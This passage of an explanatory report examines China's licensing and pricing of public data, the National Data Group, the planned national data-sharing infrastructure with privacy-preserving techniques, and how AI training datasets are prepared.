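At the same press conference, Chen said that 25 of China's 31 provinces had begun licensing data "in substance". Jiangsu and Fujian had also published trial fees. 郭 (2026), in the Economic Information Daily report *国家数据局：规范开展公共数据授权运营*, adds that the registers held more than 300,000 entries. That number includes both source data and finished products and services, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone can buy. The national ministries for education, human resources, natural resources and transport, along with the weather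 service, were further behind and still working to start licensing.

### How the government sets prices

The price depends on how the buyer uses the data. Under a 2025 joint notice from the planning commission and the National Data Administration, *关于建立公共数据资源授权运营价格形成机制的通知*, products for public governance and public-interest causes are free. An operator may charge for products that serve the development of an industry or sector, which would normally include data used to train a company's commercial model. The notice does not define the boundary between these categories, so a university laboratory with an industrial sponsor would have to ask which one applies.

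For products that are not free, the planning authority and the data authority together limit how much an operator may earn in total from its licence. The licensor sets a ceiling price for each product within that limit, and the operator then chooses what to charge, up to the ceiling.

The maximum revenue is the sum of cost, profit and tax:

maximum revenue = cost + (cost × profit rate) + tax

Cost means reasonable spending on the products the operator charges for, minus government subsidies. It includes computer systems, staff, storage, data cleaning and any payments to obtain the data. The profit rate is the average yield on ten-year government bonds in the year before the cost survey, plus up to six percentage points.

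The operator in this example is hypothetical, and its figures are illustrative. It sells one product, a credit check on small companies.

| Item | Calculation | Million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the product | | 108.0 |
| Minus government subsidy | | 8.0 |
| Cost | 108.0 − 8.0 | 100.0 |
| Profit, if the bond yield is 1.8% | 100.0 × (1.8% + 6%) | 7.8 |
| Tax | assumed | 6.0 |
| Maximum revenue | 100.0 + 7.8 + 6.0 | 113.8 |

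The ceiling could be about 2.85 yuan per check if the operator expects to sell 40 million checks a year, or 5.69 yuan if it expects to sell only 20 million with the same costs. A product with low expected sales can therefore carry a higher price, which may discourage buyers further.

Suppose the operator earns 120 million yuan in a year, about 5 percent over the maximum. The licensor would guide it to adjust its own prices. If it earned 130 million yuan, about 14 percent over, the licensor would have to change the ceilings because the deviation is more than 10 percent. The authorities review the maximum at least every three years and subtract any excess from the amount allowed in the next period.

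The formula keeps profits modest, but it also rewards spending. An operator that cuts its costs from 100 million to 90 million yuan loses 780,000 yuan of permitted profit. This is a common weakness of cost-plus pricing. The main defence is the authorities' survey of the operator's actual costs, but officials who have never run a data company may struggle to tell whether a data-cleaning job should have cost half as much.

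Provinces have started to apply the formula. Jiangxi's rules, in force since 1 October 2026, set the same six-point margin, according to the provincial planning commission's *江西出台公共数据授权运营价格新规* (2026). 吴 and 刘 (2026), in the Rednet report *从“有规可依”迈向“有价可循”*, describe a more detailed tariff in Hunan. The operator there multiplies the number of core data fields by the number of records and the number of successful requests. The price per unit falls in four steps as the volume rises.

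Under Hunan's method, a request for 20 fields about one company counts as 20 units, and a single delivery of the same fields for a million companies counts as 20 million. A bank that checks borrowers one by one can begin with a small bill, while a buyer who wants a whole table for training faces a large one from the start, even at the lower unit price. Hunan treats models, reports and "high-quality datasets" separately and leaves their prices to negotiation. The AI developers that the National Data Group wants to serve may therefore have no list price for the products they need most.

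Hunan's data company issued the tariff itself, under the guidance of provincial agencies. The national notice allows this for operators that have been in business for less than a full year, so in the early period the company that collects the fees also drafts the tariff.

### A credit rating sold across provinces

A state-owned data company in Chibi, a small city in Hubei, makes a product called 赤信通 (Chixintong), which combines public data and uses a model to rate the creditworthiness of potential borrowers. In July 2025 the company agreed to supply the ratings to Suzhou Rural Commercial Bank in Jiangsu through an API, which lets the bank's software send a query and receive a result.

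The bank gets a rating without seeing the records behind it or negotiating with each department in Chibi, which would be impractical from several hundred kilometres away. According to 新京报, the public information about the deal does not include the number of queries made since or the amount of money that changed hands. The agreement shows that a city can license, package and sell such a product across provincial borders, but not whether anyone makes money from it.

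### Should the data be free?

Economists call data a non-rival good because one person's use of it leaves no less for others. The standard argument is that the price of such goods should be close to the cost of serving one more user, which is almost nothing for a digital file. In the example above, a small lender that values a credit check at one yuan will not pay 2.85 yuan, so it goes without, even though supplying the check would have cost the operator very little. Having a single operator adds another problem, because users depend on it to offer the product they need.

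陈, 周 and 董 (2026), in *公共数据资源授权运营的模式选择、权益平衡与风险治理*, describe tensions between public benefit and profit and between wide access and monopoly. Cheng and Li, in *Analysis and Countermeasures of Public Data Authorized Operation*, find the boundary between licensed and open data unclear. A department that can earn money from a dataset has a reason to keep it off the free portal.

Supporters of licensing reply that someone has to pay for processing the data, and that companies still complain they cannot get usable public data even though free portals exist. By 2021, 18 provincial portals were offering data at no charge, according to PwC's *开放数据资产估值白皮书* (2021), a white paper on valuing open data.

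The reply about cost has merit. Departments that get nothing for cleaning up their data tend to do it badly or not at all. Jiangxi plans to return part of the operator's profits to the departments that supply the data, so that they can improve it. A department that opens its data for free gets no such reward, and is blamed if something leaks. Processing does have to be paid for, but the government could fund it from taxes and give the results away, as it does with roads and statistics.

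The argument from the portals is weaker. If open data is as hard to use as Zheng Lei told the People's Daily, companies stayed away because the files were bad, and the fact that they were free had little to do with it. The portals' record therefore supports spending more on data, but not charging for it.

A fairer test would change the price of data that was already good, as the United States did with its Landsat satellite images. The US Geological Survey sold about 25,000 images in its best year. After it made the archive free in 2008, users downloaded more than a million images within a year, so the price had clearly kept many people away.

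Government data licensed to a single operator in China can still reach many users. Public-interest uses are free, and the ban on further development by the operator leaves room for other companies. In Guizhou, 154 companies had joined the province's licensed data platform by May 2026 and had developed 109 products from its data, 新京报 reports. These figures don't show how many of the products have buyers.

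In *数据要素的类别与定价*, 王, 张, 窦 and colleagues (2024) modelled the price of data that is best for society and the price that is most profitable. They can coincide, depending on how good the data is and how well buyers can use it. Below a certain level of quality, though, the gap between the two prices widens as the data improves. If China's public data is still below that level, cleaning it up could sharpen the dispute over prices before easing it.

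Charging for government data is easiest to justify when the data is expensive to process, as with medical images that specialists have to label. It is much harder to justify for weather readings or company registrations, which are cheap to clean and useful to almost everyone. Under the Chinese rules, the buyer's purpose determines whether data is free, so a start-up may have to pay for both kinds. A rule based on the cost of preparing the data would probably prevent fewer people from using it.

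### The European and British approaches

The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, restricts exclusive deals for government data that is too sensitive to publish, for example because it contains personal details or trade secrets. Public bodies may give one company an exclusive right to reuse such data only if a service in the general interest would otherwise be impossible, and for no more than 12 months.

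China's five-year maximum is not directly comparable with the European rule, because a Chinese licence need not be exclusive and the operator must offer its products fairly to the market. But the trial rules do not ban exclusive licences. A province that gave one company sole access to its files for five years would find it very hard to defend the deal under the European rule.

The two systems also price data differently. For data that European governments can publish, the Open Data Directive of 2019 generally limits charges to the extra cost of supplying it. It makes certain valuable data, including most weather data, free. Public bodies that have to earn income can charge more, with a return of up to five percentage points above a European Central Bank interest rate. This is close to China's six points above the bond yield, which is the general rule for commercial buyers there rather than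 an exception.

Britain is building a National Data Library, which the Labour Party promised before the 2024 election. The government has set aside more than 100 million pounds for it. The library is supposed to make it easier for researchers and companies to find and combine public data. An official plan of January 2025 called for making at least five important datasets available for AI work. The library shares the National Data Group's broad aim, but it is a government programme, not a company that has to earn a return for shareholders.

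These cases help test a claim made after the launch of the National Data Group. According to China Daily, Zhang Xianghong called it "a pioneering move globally". The state television report *数据领域“国家队”登场！* (2026) uses the phrase 先行先试, which officials usually apply to trying something before others do, a slightly more modest claim than "world first".

The National Data Group is unusual in its breadth, though for now that breadth exists mainly in its mandate. Neither the EU nor Britain has a central state company meant to develop data from every industry. There are narrower precedents, both for state-owned companies that sell public data and for national schemes that control access to sensitive data. Ordnance Survey, the British mapping agency, has been a government-owned company since 2015 and sells licences to its maps. Since 2019, Finland has had an authority, Findata, that grants permits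 for the use of health and social data.

### The group's own licences

There is no public record of any ministry, province or city licensing the National Data Group to operate government data. Xinhua's explainer on the launch lists the group's tasks but does not mention a licence. The group's cooperation agreement with Hebei province names authorised operation as a field for joint work, according to Yicai's *河北省人民政府与国家数据集团签署合作框架协议* (2026), but the agreement is a framework, not a licence.

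Each ministry and local government licenses its own data, and the National Data Administration coordinates the system. The rules do not provide for a single national licence covering every ministry's data, so the group would need at least four separate agreements to work with national data on education, land, transport and weather. Each agreement would have its own plan, selection process and expiry date. The group's status as a central enterprise might help it win these agreements, but it has no right to them under the rules.

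Xiong'an may be the quickest place to get a first licence. The People's Daily article describes the conditions for licensing and trading data there as "basically mature". Liang Zhihao, a deputy head of Xiong'an's data bureau, told the newspaper that his bureau meets the group every week and that they already work together on online government services and digital identity.

Xiong'an holds a tenth of the group's shares, so if its local government licensed data to the group, it would be choosing a company in which it has a financial interest, under rules that require a fair competition. An open tender with published scores would remove most doubts about fairness, but the rules also allow a private negotiation, which would remove very few.

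## How data is meant to move between organisations

A company licensed to use a ministry's data still needs a link between its computers and the ministry's. The National Data Group's role as leader in connecting data infrastructure concerns these links. The best guide to that role is the *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), a plan by the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the National Data Administration and the industry ministry. It describes a national system in which an organisation can find data held by another, agree on terms and use it, sometimes without receiving a copy.

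### What the organisations need in common

The guidelines call for five things that every participant would share:

- A common identifier for each dataset, which works like the ISBN on a book. Two systems can then tell that they are dealing with the same data.
- Registered identities for people, companies and machines. If Beijing has already checked a company, a hospital in Fuzhou should not have to check it again.
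- Standard interfaces, which fix the form in which one system asks another for data and gets a reply.
- A "one-ledger" catalogue of data held by government and companies, from the national level down to the county. Each participant would keep its own part of the catalogue.
- A secure, fast network to carry requests, results and, where the terms allow it, the data itself.

According to technical documents from 2025, an organisation joins by installing a connector, software that sits between its databases and those of other organisations. An official explainer on the technology news site Laoyaoba describes regional and industry nodes above the connectors, with a national layer at the top. The regional and industry nodes manage identifiers, keep track of data products and monitor activity, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

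The catalogue is supposed to link public data, personal data and "voluntarily disclosed" company data. Companies account for most of the growth in China's data, but because their disclosure is voluntary, the catalogue could cover government files well and still contain few of the factory and equipment records that AI developers want.

### The timetable and the progress so far

The guidelines set aside 2024 to 2026 for testing different technical approaches and writing standards. Construction follows in 2027 and 2028 and should reach most large and mid-sized cities. The "main structure" should be in place by 2029.

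The introduction to CSET's translation describes a plan to make all or most of the data in question discoverable in a single catalogue by 2029, with construction of the catalogue starting in 2027. But the guidelines set no target for the share of data that should be discoverable. The translators also point out that the guidelines don't name the ministries that will carry out and enforce the plan.

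The testing phase is due to end this month, and the standards are only partly ready. *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024), the national guide to data standards, set a goal of more than 30 basic national standards by the end of 2026. A Shanghai government policy page, *数据政策Digital Policy*, includes a call for comments on 22 drafts, one of which defines basic terms.

Connections have also started late. In August 2026 the logistics and trade company Wanlian Yida announced that its data platform was the first to connect to Beijing's regional node under a new interconnection standard (*万联易达可信数据空间接入北京区域功能节点*, 2026). This was 19 months after the guidelines, even though Beijing has more technical staff than almost any other city in China. The announcement describes a successful compatibility test but mentions no customer who has since used the link.

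### One request, from the listing to the log

Suppose a hospital in Fuzhou has 200,000 chest scans, and a company in Beijing wants to use them to train a model to detect early lung disease. The draft documents that SESEC lists cover several steps in this kind of data sharing, including access, digital contracts and controls on use.

The hospital registers its identity, installs a connector and publishes a description of the scans, which stay on its servers. The description may be wrong. If the hospital counts a scan as labelled when a junior doctor has typed one word next to it, the company may find out only after it has paid. A cautious hospital may not list any of its data.

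The company then searches the catalogue through Beijing's node, which passes the query to Fujian's. Both nodes have to be running and use the same terms for medical images. A search for "lung nodule" could miss a dataset that the hospital filed under "chest CT".

Next, the two sides agree on a digital contract that software can read. It might let the company train one model on the scans until 30 June and forbid it to share them. A connector can enforce a date or a limit on the number of runs, but it can't detect whether the company later uses the model to price health insurance. To prevent that use, the hospital needs an ordinary contract and a court to enforce it. The hospital must also have the legal right to offer the scans, which a connector can't establish.

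The company sends its training program to the hospital or to a secure computing centre. The program may crash on files from an old scanner, and engineers who can't look at the files will struggle to work out why. A malicious program could hide patients' details in what looks like an ordinary set of model parameters, so someone has to inspect the code before it runs.

Before the result leaves, a reviewer or a filter checks it. A table that covers only three patients may reveal the identity of one of them. A trained model is harder to check because it consists of millions of numbers and can retain traces of the scans. Strict review protects the patients, but if it takes several weeks, developers will look for data elsewhere.

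Finally, the connectors record who used the scans, when and under which contract. The hospital can use this record to send a bill or prove a breach. It covers only what happens inside the system, so it would not show that an employee had photographed a screen.

A real transaction between Wenzhou and Fuzhou, which Fuzhou's data bureau announced in May 2026, was simpler. According to 新京报, the Wenzhou side combined local telecom and government data into a standardised product and sent it to Fuzhou over a dedicated data network. China Mobile's Fujian branch merged the product with its own data to improve its network and target its services. The partners removed identifying details, encrypted the transfer, limited who could use the data and logged its movements. China Mobile was one of the partners, so the deal is weak evidence that organisations that don't know each other would trust the system.

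The same article reports that 2,949 exabytes of data moved between provinces in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. This is more than all the data stored in China, so it presumably includes a lot of ordinary internet traffic. The amount moved between provinces also grew more slowly than data production.

### How to use data without seeing it

Chinese officials often promise data that is "usable but not visible" (可用不可见). Several techniques partly achieve this, and they differ mainly in whom the hospital has to trust.

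A trusted data space is a shared system in which organisations use each other's data under agreed and enforced conditions. An operator admits the members, supplies common services and keeps records. Software turns each holder's conditions into limits on who may use the data, when, where and for what. Europe has similar systems, such as the car industry's Catena-X. *Grasping the Global Wave of Data Elements* (Feng, Chi and colleagues, 2026) includes Catena-X among its model cases. The limits work only while the software controls access to the data. A member who gets an unprotected copy of a file can take it elsewhere, so sensitive data needs more protection than a data space offers by itself.

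Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. The usual method is to split each secret number into random-looking pieces. Suppose a health agency wants to know how many patients with a rare disease two hospitals have in total, and neither hospital will reveal its number. Hospital A has 340 patients and Hospital B has 215. They agree to count like a three-digit odometer, which goes back to 000 after 999.

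Hospital A picks a random number, 782, and keeps it. It sends Hospital B 558, because 782 + 558 = 1,340, which the odometer shows as 340. Hospital B splits its 215 the same way, keeping 748 and sending 467 to Hospital A.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Both pieces on the odometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's total | 782 | 558 | 340 |
| B's total | 467 | 748 | 215 |
| Sum | 249 | 306 | 555 |

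Each hospital adds up its own column and sends the sum to the agency, which adds 249 and 306 to get the correct total, 555. Hospital B learns nothing about the 340, because 558 is consistent with any number from 0 to 999, depending on what Hospital A kept.

The agency must not tell the hospitals the total, since Hospital A could subtract its own 340 from 555 to get Hospital B's number. The method can't prevent this, because either hospital can work out the other's number from the sum of the two. With three or more hospitals, the agency could publish the total more safely, as long as the hospitals didn't pool their numbers to work out the remaining one.

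Addition is cheap because each hospital works alone. Multiplication is much more expensive. If A holds x₁ and y₁, B holds x₂ and y₂, and the secret numbers are x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, then:

x × y = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂

The terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁ each combine a number from A with a number from B. The hospitals therefore have to exchange more disguised messages to multiply than to add. A large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces.

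Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the data. A coordinator sends each hospital a copy of the model, and the hospital trains it on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters. The coordinator averages the changes from all the hospitals and starts another round. These changes can reveal a lot about the training data. In 2019, researchers at MIT reconstructed training images from such changes. The usual defence is to add up the hospitals' changes with secret sharing, so that the coordinator sees only the sum. This takes little computation because it needs only addition.

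Trusted hardware is a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read them. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program is running, and the hospital can check this before it releases the key to its data. The hospital therefore has to trust the chip's maker. In 2025, researchers in the United States extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars, though they needed physical access to the server. The NDRC guidelines call for protection against backdoors built into chips, which are a particular worry with foreign hardware.

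A blockchain can reveal changes to the log. Each new entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and several organisations keep copies. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next entry, and the altered log differs from the other copies. But a blockchain can't show whether an entry was true when it was created.

### Which techniques can train a large model

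| Technique | Cost in speed | Use in training large models |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted data space | Little extra computing, but approvals take time | Practical if the holder allows a copy or training on site |
| Secure multi-party computation | Often thousands of times slower | Impractical; better for totals, matching records and small models |
| Federated learning | Depends on the network and the slowest member | Possible, mainly for adapting an existing model |
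| Trusted hardware | A few percent in good conditions, more when data moves on and off the chip often | The most practical way to keep data hidden |
| Blockchain log | Very small if it stores only fingerprints | Useful as a record, but it does not hide data |

The figures for secure multi-party computation are the most discouraging. In 2023 a team from Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, used it to run a language model with 7 billion parameters. Each token (a word or part of a word) took about five minutes to produce, so a 300-token answer would take 25 hours. Later systems are considerably faster, but even a hundredfold improvement would not be enough for training, which involves processing billions of tokens.

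Federated learning's main problem, slow communication, is more manageable. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes, which take almost two minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Ordinary training across many chips shares updates at every step, so this delay would make it impractically slow. Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that separate groups of computers could train a language model together while communicating 500 times less. A hospital can also train a small add-on to an existing model and send only that. The hospital still needs suitable chips and people who can run them, and most hospitals have neither.

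The slowdown from trusted hardware can be barely noticeable. In 2024, Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most language-model queries on Nvidia's H100 chip. The test did not cover training models across thousands of chips, and the result may not apply to Chinese processors.

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that AI developers want to look at their training data, because they find duplicates, bad labels and nonsense by reading samples. If they can't see the data, they have to rely on someone else to have cleaned it properly. Making data "usable but not visible" therefore suits credit checks better than AI training. For large general models, the group will probably have to deliver copies of datasets or let developers train in a supervised centre.

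### The national pilots

The National Data Administration's action plan of November 2024 calls for more than 100 trusted data spaces by 2028. Of the first 63 pilots, 28 are run by companies, 22 are for industries and 13 are for cities. Yicai reports that Xiong'an has a pilot of each type. Feng and colleagues count more than 900 planned or working uses across more than 20 provinces and municipalities. They work at a research institute of China Unicom, one of the group's owners.

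By November 2026 the pilots had produced 457 high-quality datasets and 136 specialised AI models, according to state television's *我国首批可信数据空间创新发展试点取得阶段性进展* (2026). That is about seven datasets and two models per pilot. The national survey counted more than 110,000 high-quality datasets for 2025, so the pilots' contribution is small, though a dataset that several competitors built together may be worth more than hundreds that one company made for itself.

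Shanghai has one of the most developed city systems. The city's data company runs it, a municipal data centre supplies public data, and the local exchange registers products. At the Hongqiao transport hub, which more than 1.1 million people use every day, travellers can see metro services, special bus routes and taxi queues together in one app. Shen Ke, the data company's chief data officer, told state television that suppliers can now see who uses their data, where and how. The app solves a real coordination problem, but the data it shows travellers is not very sensitive. Feng and colleagues also describe the use of electricity and logistics records in Shanghai to assess small businesses for loans, which is a harder test of the privacy controls.

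A second round of pilots began on 19 November 2026. *国家数据局：开展新一批可信数据空间创新发展试点* (2026), also by state television, says the round focuses on supplying data for training and running AI. Participants will test new ways of charging, such as by the number of tokens or by how well the data works in practice. This could help because sellers struggle to price a dataset before anyone knows what it can do. But if a model improves after training on 50 datasets, the owners will find it hard to agree on how much each one contributed.

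China should reach its 2028 target for the number of data spaces fairly easily, at least nominally. Shanghai alone added 18 municipal pilots in December 2025. But the number of data spaces is little indication of whether a member of one can use data in another, which matters more for a national market.

### What the networks and power grids contribute

The group's corporate owners already have much of the physical equipment, including data centres and the power supply to run them. But they have not announced any transfer of it to the group, so the group may have to rent capacity from them.

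Network speed matters most when a dataset has to move. A collection of 100 terabytes takes more than nine days to cross a one-gigabit line that carries nothing else. On a 400-gigabit optical link, the type the guidelines call for between the main computing centres, it takes about 33 minutes. The techniques that keep data in place need less capacity for bulk transfers, but secure multi-party computation needs very short delays because the parties exchange many messages.

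The national computing network links data centres in the crowded east with sites in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The government began building it on a large scale in 2022, under the slogan "eastern data, western computing" (东数西算). Distant centres are suitable for model training because a delay of a few hundredths of a second at the start doesn't matter for a job that runs for weeks. The plan also covers storage, and in June 2026 the National Data Administration encouraged the construction of centres to store large datasets that combine text, images and other material, Yicai reported.

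The grid companies can also help decide when and where computers run. Training jobs can be delayed until a windy night in the west, when more wind power is available, but a doctor querying a database needs an immediate answer. China Southern Power Grid has the most concrete plan of any shareholder. Yu Yun, head of its digital department, told the People's Daily that the company would use its energy data space as a base and link it to National Data Group's national platform. She gave no date, and National Data Group has not yet publicly described the platform.

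### Several systems at once

China is building this infrastructure in six ways. The guidelines support trusted data spaces, privacy-preserving computation and blockchain, as well as three other approaches. "Data fields" (数场) combine trading, networks and computing in an area. Data switching networks (数联网) deliver data between members. "Data components" (数据元件) are standardised intermediate products that separate the original records from the applications that use them.

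Provinces have already chosen different designs. Jiangsu has opted for data fields and data switching networks, according to 江苏省数据局's *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026), while Shanghai built its city data space around blockchain and privacy-preserving computation. According to the explainer on Laoyaoba, differences in design between regions, industries and companies have hindered connections. Two researchers at the State Information Center, a government think tank, make a similar point in the 新京报 article and add that inconsistent interfaces and security rules raise the cost of moving data between regions.

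Even systems that use the same technique can be incompatible. In December 2024 an industry association published *多方安全计算互联互通技术规范* (2024), a standard for connecting different secure multi-party computation systems. Without such a standard, two hospitals might both buy this kind of software and still be unable to add their totals together.

Common standards matter because they reduce the number of connections that have to be built. If each of the 63 pilot data spaces had its own format, connecting every pair directly would take 1,953 links. With one common format, each data space would need only one adapter, or 63 in all. For 100 data spaces, the totals would be 4,950 links or 100 adapters.

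The variety is partly deliberate, since the guidelines allow three years to try different approaches. The six options also overlap. A data space can keep its log on a blockchain, and a data field can include privacy-preserving computation. Two provinces whose systems have different labels may therefore need only a way to translate identities and catalogue entries between them. But the trials could become permanent systems before the common standards are ready, because each one acquires customers, staff and a supplier with a maintenance contract.

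Supporters of the National Data Group say that a national company can prevent this. Li Jin of the China Enterprise Research Institute told Yicai that the group needs to unify standards, rules and procedures. In *成立国家数据集团有何深意* (2026), the newspaper Beijing Daily looks forward to companies using data as people use electricity, without asking which power station it came from.

The comparison with electricity is limited because organisations that share data also need shared definitions. Once two grids run at the same frequency and voltage, power from Yunnan can light a lamp in Guangdong. But two hospitals with identical connectors can still mean different things by "smoker" if one counts people who gave up last year and the other doesn't. Doctors have to settle that definition, and telecom executives can't do it for them.

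The group also has less authority than its supporters suggest. A national technical committee drafts the standards, and provincial data companies answer to their own governments. 新京报 notes that no public announcement has divided the work between the group and these companies or made the companies its branches. A 2026 policy forbids local governments to restrict data flows with unreasonable conditions, but a province can comply and still have an incompatible system.

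The group has some commercial influence. If its five corporate owners adopted the same connector, many suppliers would have to support it. The group could also refuse to buy datasets without standard identifiers. Some local officials would welcome a common platform. Liu Yonggang, who runs the data bureau in the Hebei city of Zhangjiakou, told Science and Technology Daily that he hoped to license local public data through a national platform.

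Imposing a standard too early may lock in a bad design. 邬, 张, 王 and colleagues (2026) argue in *新型数据基础设施建设的理论构想与原型系统研究* that current systems cannot combine security, low cost and compatibility. They propose networks that adapt to each task and use existing equipment. Theirs is one of many competing designs, but they are right to worry about existing equipment. A province that has just paid for a working system has little reason to replace it, so the National Data Group will probably achieve more by supplying free adapters than by demanding that everyone start again.

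## Turning data into training material for AI

Raw data from a power station is rarely ready to train an AI model. A file may contain thousands of copies of the same image and the names of staff, but no record of what went wrong when a transformer failed. The value of the datasets that the National Data Group has promised will depend on the work done to prepare the raw data. The group has not yet announced any datasets.

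### From photographs to a dataset

Under the official definition, a high-quality dataset must be collected, cleaned and labelled, and must also make AI models work better, according to JRJ's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), a machine-written news item on the official figures. Inspecting the files can't confirm that improvement, so someone has to train a model on them.

The People's Daily reported that at a meeting in Xiamen in November 2026, the National Data Administration described four steps for building such a dataset: define what the AI needs, process the data, have specialists label it, and test the quality. Processing involves several common jobs, which the following invented example illustrates. A company wants a model that spots oil leaking from transformers, and 20 power stations give it 2 million photographs from fixed cameras and inspection robots.

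| Step | What changes | Photographs left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | Nothing yet | 2,000,000 |
| Selection | Only pictures of transformers remain | 600,000 |
| Removal of duplicates | One picture remains for each distinct view | 90,000 |
| Cleaning | Black, blurred and wrongly dated pictures go | 80,000 |
| Removal of personal details | Faces and number plates become blurs; staff names go | 80,000 |
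| Labelling | Each leak gets an outline and a grade | 80,000, of which 1,600 show leaks |
| Documentation | The files get a written description | 80,000 |
| Testing | Four stations' pictures stay out of training | 64,000 to train, 16,000 to test |

Poor selection can ruin a model. If an engineer throws out the night pictures because they are dark, the model will miss leaks at night.

Duplicates pile up because a fixed camera that takes a picture every minute produces 1,440 nearly identical ones a day. A model trained on all of them mostly learns what one wall looks like. Text has the same problem. Engineers cut each document into short overlapping runs of words and compare the results:

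similarity = runs that both documents contain ÷ all distinct runs in the two documents

If two accident notices have 100 runs each and share 90, their similarity is 90 ÷ 110, or 0.82. With a cut-off of 0.8, one of the notices is removed. Google researchers reported in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a popular collection of web text. Models they trained without the duplicates repeated memorised passages about a tenth as often, so removing duplicates also helps with privacy.

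Cleaning corrects dates, units and file formats and removes broken files. It can also remove valid data, as when an engineer deletes temperature readings that seem impossible but were recorded just before a fire.

Removing personal details does little harm to the training data in the transformer example, because the model doesn't need faces, but it can make medical data much less useful. When the city data company in Qingdao prepares medical records for training, it keeps only features such as sex, age and disease, according to Workers' Daily. This protects patients, but a diagnostic model would learn more from the scans and the doctors' notes. The company also gives rare diseases more weight when it divides the income from a dataset, with 3.0 for muscular atrophy and 1.2 for high blood pressure. That makes economic sense, but patients with rare diseases are also the easiest to identify,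 since a city may have only one teenage girl with a particular condition.

To label a picture for training, a technician outlines any leak and grades it, a colleague does the same without seeing the first answer, and an expert settles any disagreement. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), a list of datasets that developers want, specifies 99 percent labelling accuracy for footage of people handling objects. That standard would be too low for the pictures of electrical transformers, because one percent of 80,000 pictures is 800 wrong labels, half the number of leaks. If most of the errors were missed leaks, the model would learn to miss leaks too.

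Rare faults have to be labelled by experienced people, who are expensive. Officials in Xiamen said labelling was moving from general workers to experts, and from simple labels to "process labelling" (过程标注), which presumably means recording how an expert reached a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

Documentation is tedious and easy to skip, but a buyer needs to know where the pictures came from, who may use them, what counted as a leak and what is missing. If none of the 20 stations is in the north, a customer in Harbin should know that the model was trained without pictures of snow.

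Testing needs some care as well. Pictures from one station must not appear in both the training and the test material, or the model will get credit for recognising a familiar wall. Plain accuracy is also misleading: only 2 percent of the pictures show leaks, so a model that never reports a leak is right 98 percent of the time. Testers therefore count the share of real leaks that the model finds and the share of its alarms that are real. If the 16,000 test pictures contain 320 leaks, and the model finds 272 of them and raises 128 false alarms, the figures are:

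- leaks found: 272 ÷ 320 = 85%
- alarms that are real: 272 ÷ (272 + 128) = 68%

If a model trained on the raw files scores just as well, the company has wasted its money on cleaning.

### What developers need at each stage

The photographs would help build one narrow tool, but developers of large language models need several kinds of data. The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft that CSET translated, lists data for pre-training, adapting models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), evaluation and agents.

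A model gets its general knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The Chinese company Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens to pre-train Qwen3, its 2025 family of models. At this stage, variety matters more than the value of any one document, so a national company with a few excellent archives would make only a small difference.

Developers use specialist data to adapt a trained model to a particular job. For a power company, the data might consist of manuals, fault reports, and questions with answers that a senior engineer has approved. A few thousand good examples can noticeably change how a model behaves, and most of the cost of producing them is the engineer's time.

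AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, need records of how work is done. A useful record would show, for example, that an engineer read an alarm, checked the temperature history, ruled out a faulty sensor and then shut the transformer down. It would also show what happened afterwards. Company databases usually contain the alarm and the shutdown but little of what happened in between. If nobody kept such records, the group couldn't buy them from its shareholders and would have to pay people to make them.

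Data for training robots must be even more exact. An earlier Beijing list, from March 2026, specifies at least 30 frames a second and sensor clocks that agree to within 16 milliseconds. A robot hand moving at one metre a second travels 1.6 centimetres in that time, so looser timing could pair an image of the hand touching a cup with a touch reading taken before the hand reached it.

Test sets are most useful when developers can't see them. Once the questions are on the web, they get into training text, and scores rise even if the model is no better. Wang Chunhui, the Nanjing professor, told Southern Metropolis Daily that he expects the group to supply both training and test datasets and to lower the cost of complying with the law. A company that sold both could write tests that favour models trained on its own data, so it would be better for someone else to write the tests.

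### The national programme

China was building datasets on a large scale well before it had a National Data Group. SESEC reports that six state institutes published guidelines for building them in August 2025, under the administration's direction. By the end of that year, the administration and 26 ministries had set 140 pilot tasks and chosen 72 "chain leaders" (链主), large organisations meant to involve their suppliers in the work, according to *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025). Five national standards now cover matters such as file formats and how to classify a dataset.

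The administration issued its final plan in June 2026. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions to Accelerate the Development* (2026) summarises the plan's six lines of work, which include expanding supply, improving labelling and getting people to pay. The April draft promised only "a number of" datasets, companies and tools by the end of 2028, a target vague enough to be very easy to meet. The draft also proposed widening fair use under copyright, which matters for text because publishers own much of the best Chinese writing. Trivium China's *NDA's sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) judges that the authorities are struggling with intellectual property in AI data.

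The 104 model cases that the administration published in August 2025 give a better idea of what officials count as a good dataset. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List of National Exemplary High-quality Dataset* (2025) describes four of them:

- China Mobile's collection for developing large models, with more than 10 terabytes in 17 parts, including technical Chinese text
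- Images for inspection and safety control at wind, solar, hydro and thermal power plants of the generating company China Huadian
- A solar company's data for designing energy-saving systems
- A public credit file with more than 80 billion records from 47 ministries and 31 provincial-level bodies

These four datasets have little in common except the name. A model can learn a task from the Huadian images. The credit file is a vast administrative database, and the province's description mentions its use in government services and "social governance" but no model trained on it. Two of the four come from companies close to the National Data Group, so the group's owners can evidently build datasets without it. China Mobile is a shareholder, and the Huadian images come from a unit of NARI, a subsidiary of State Grid.

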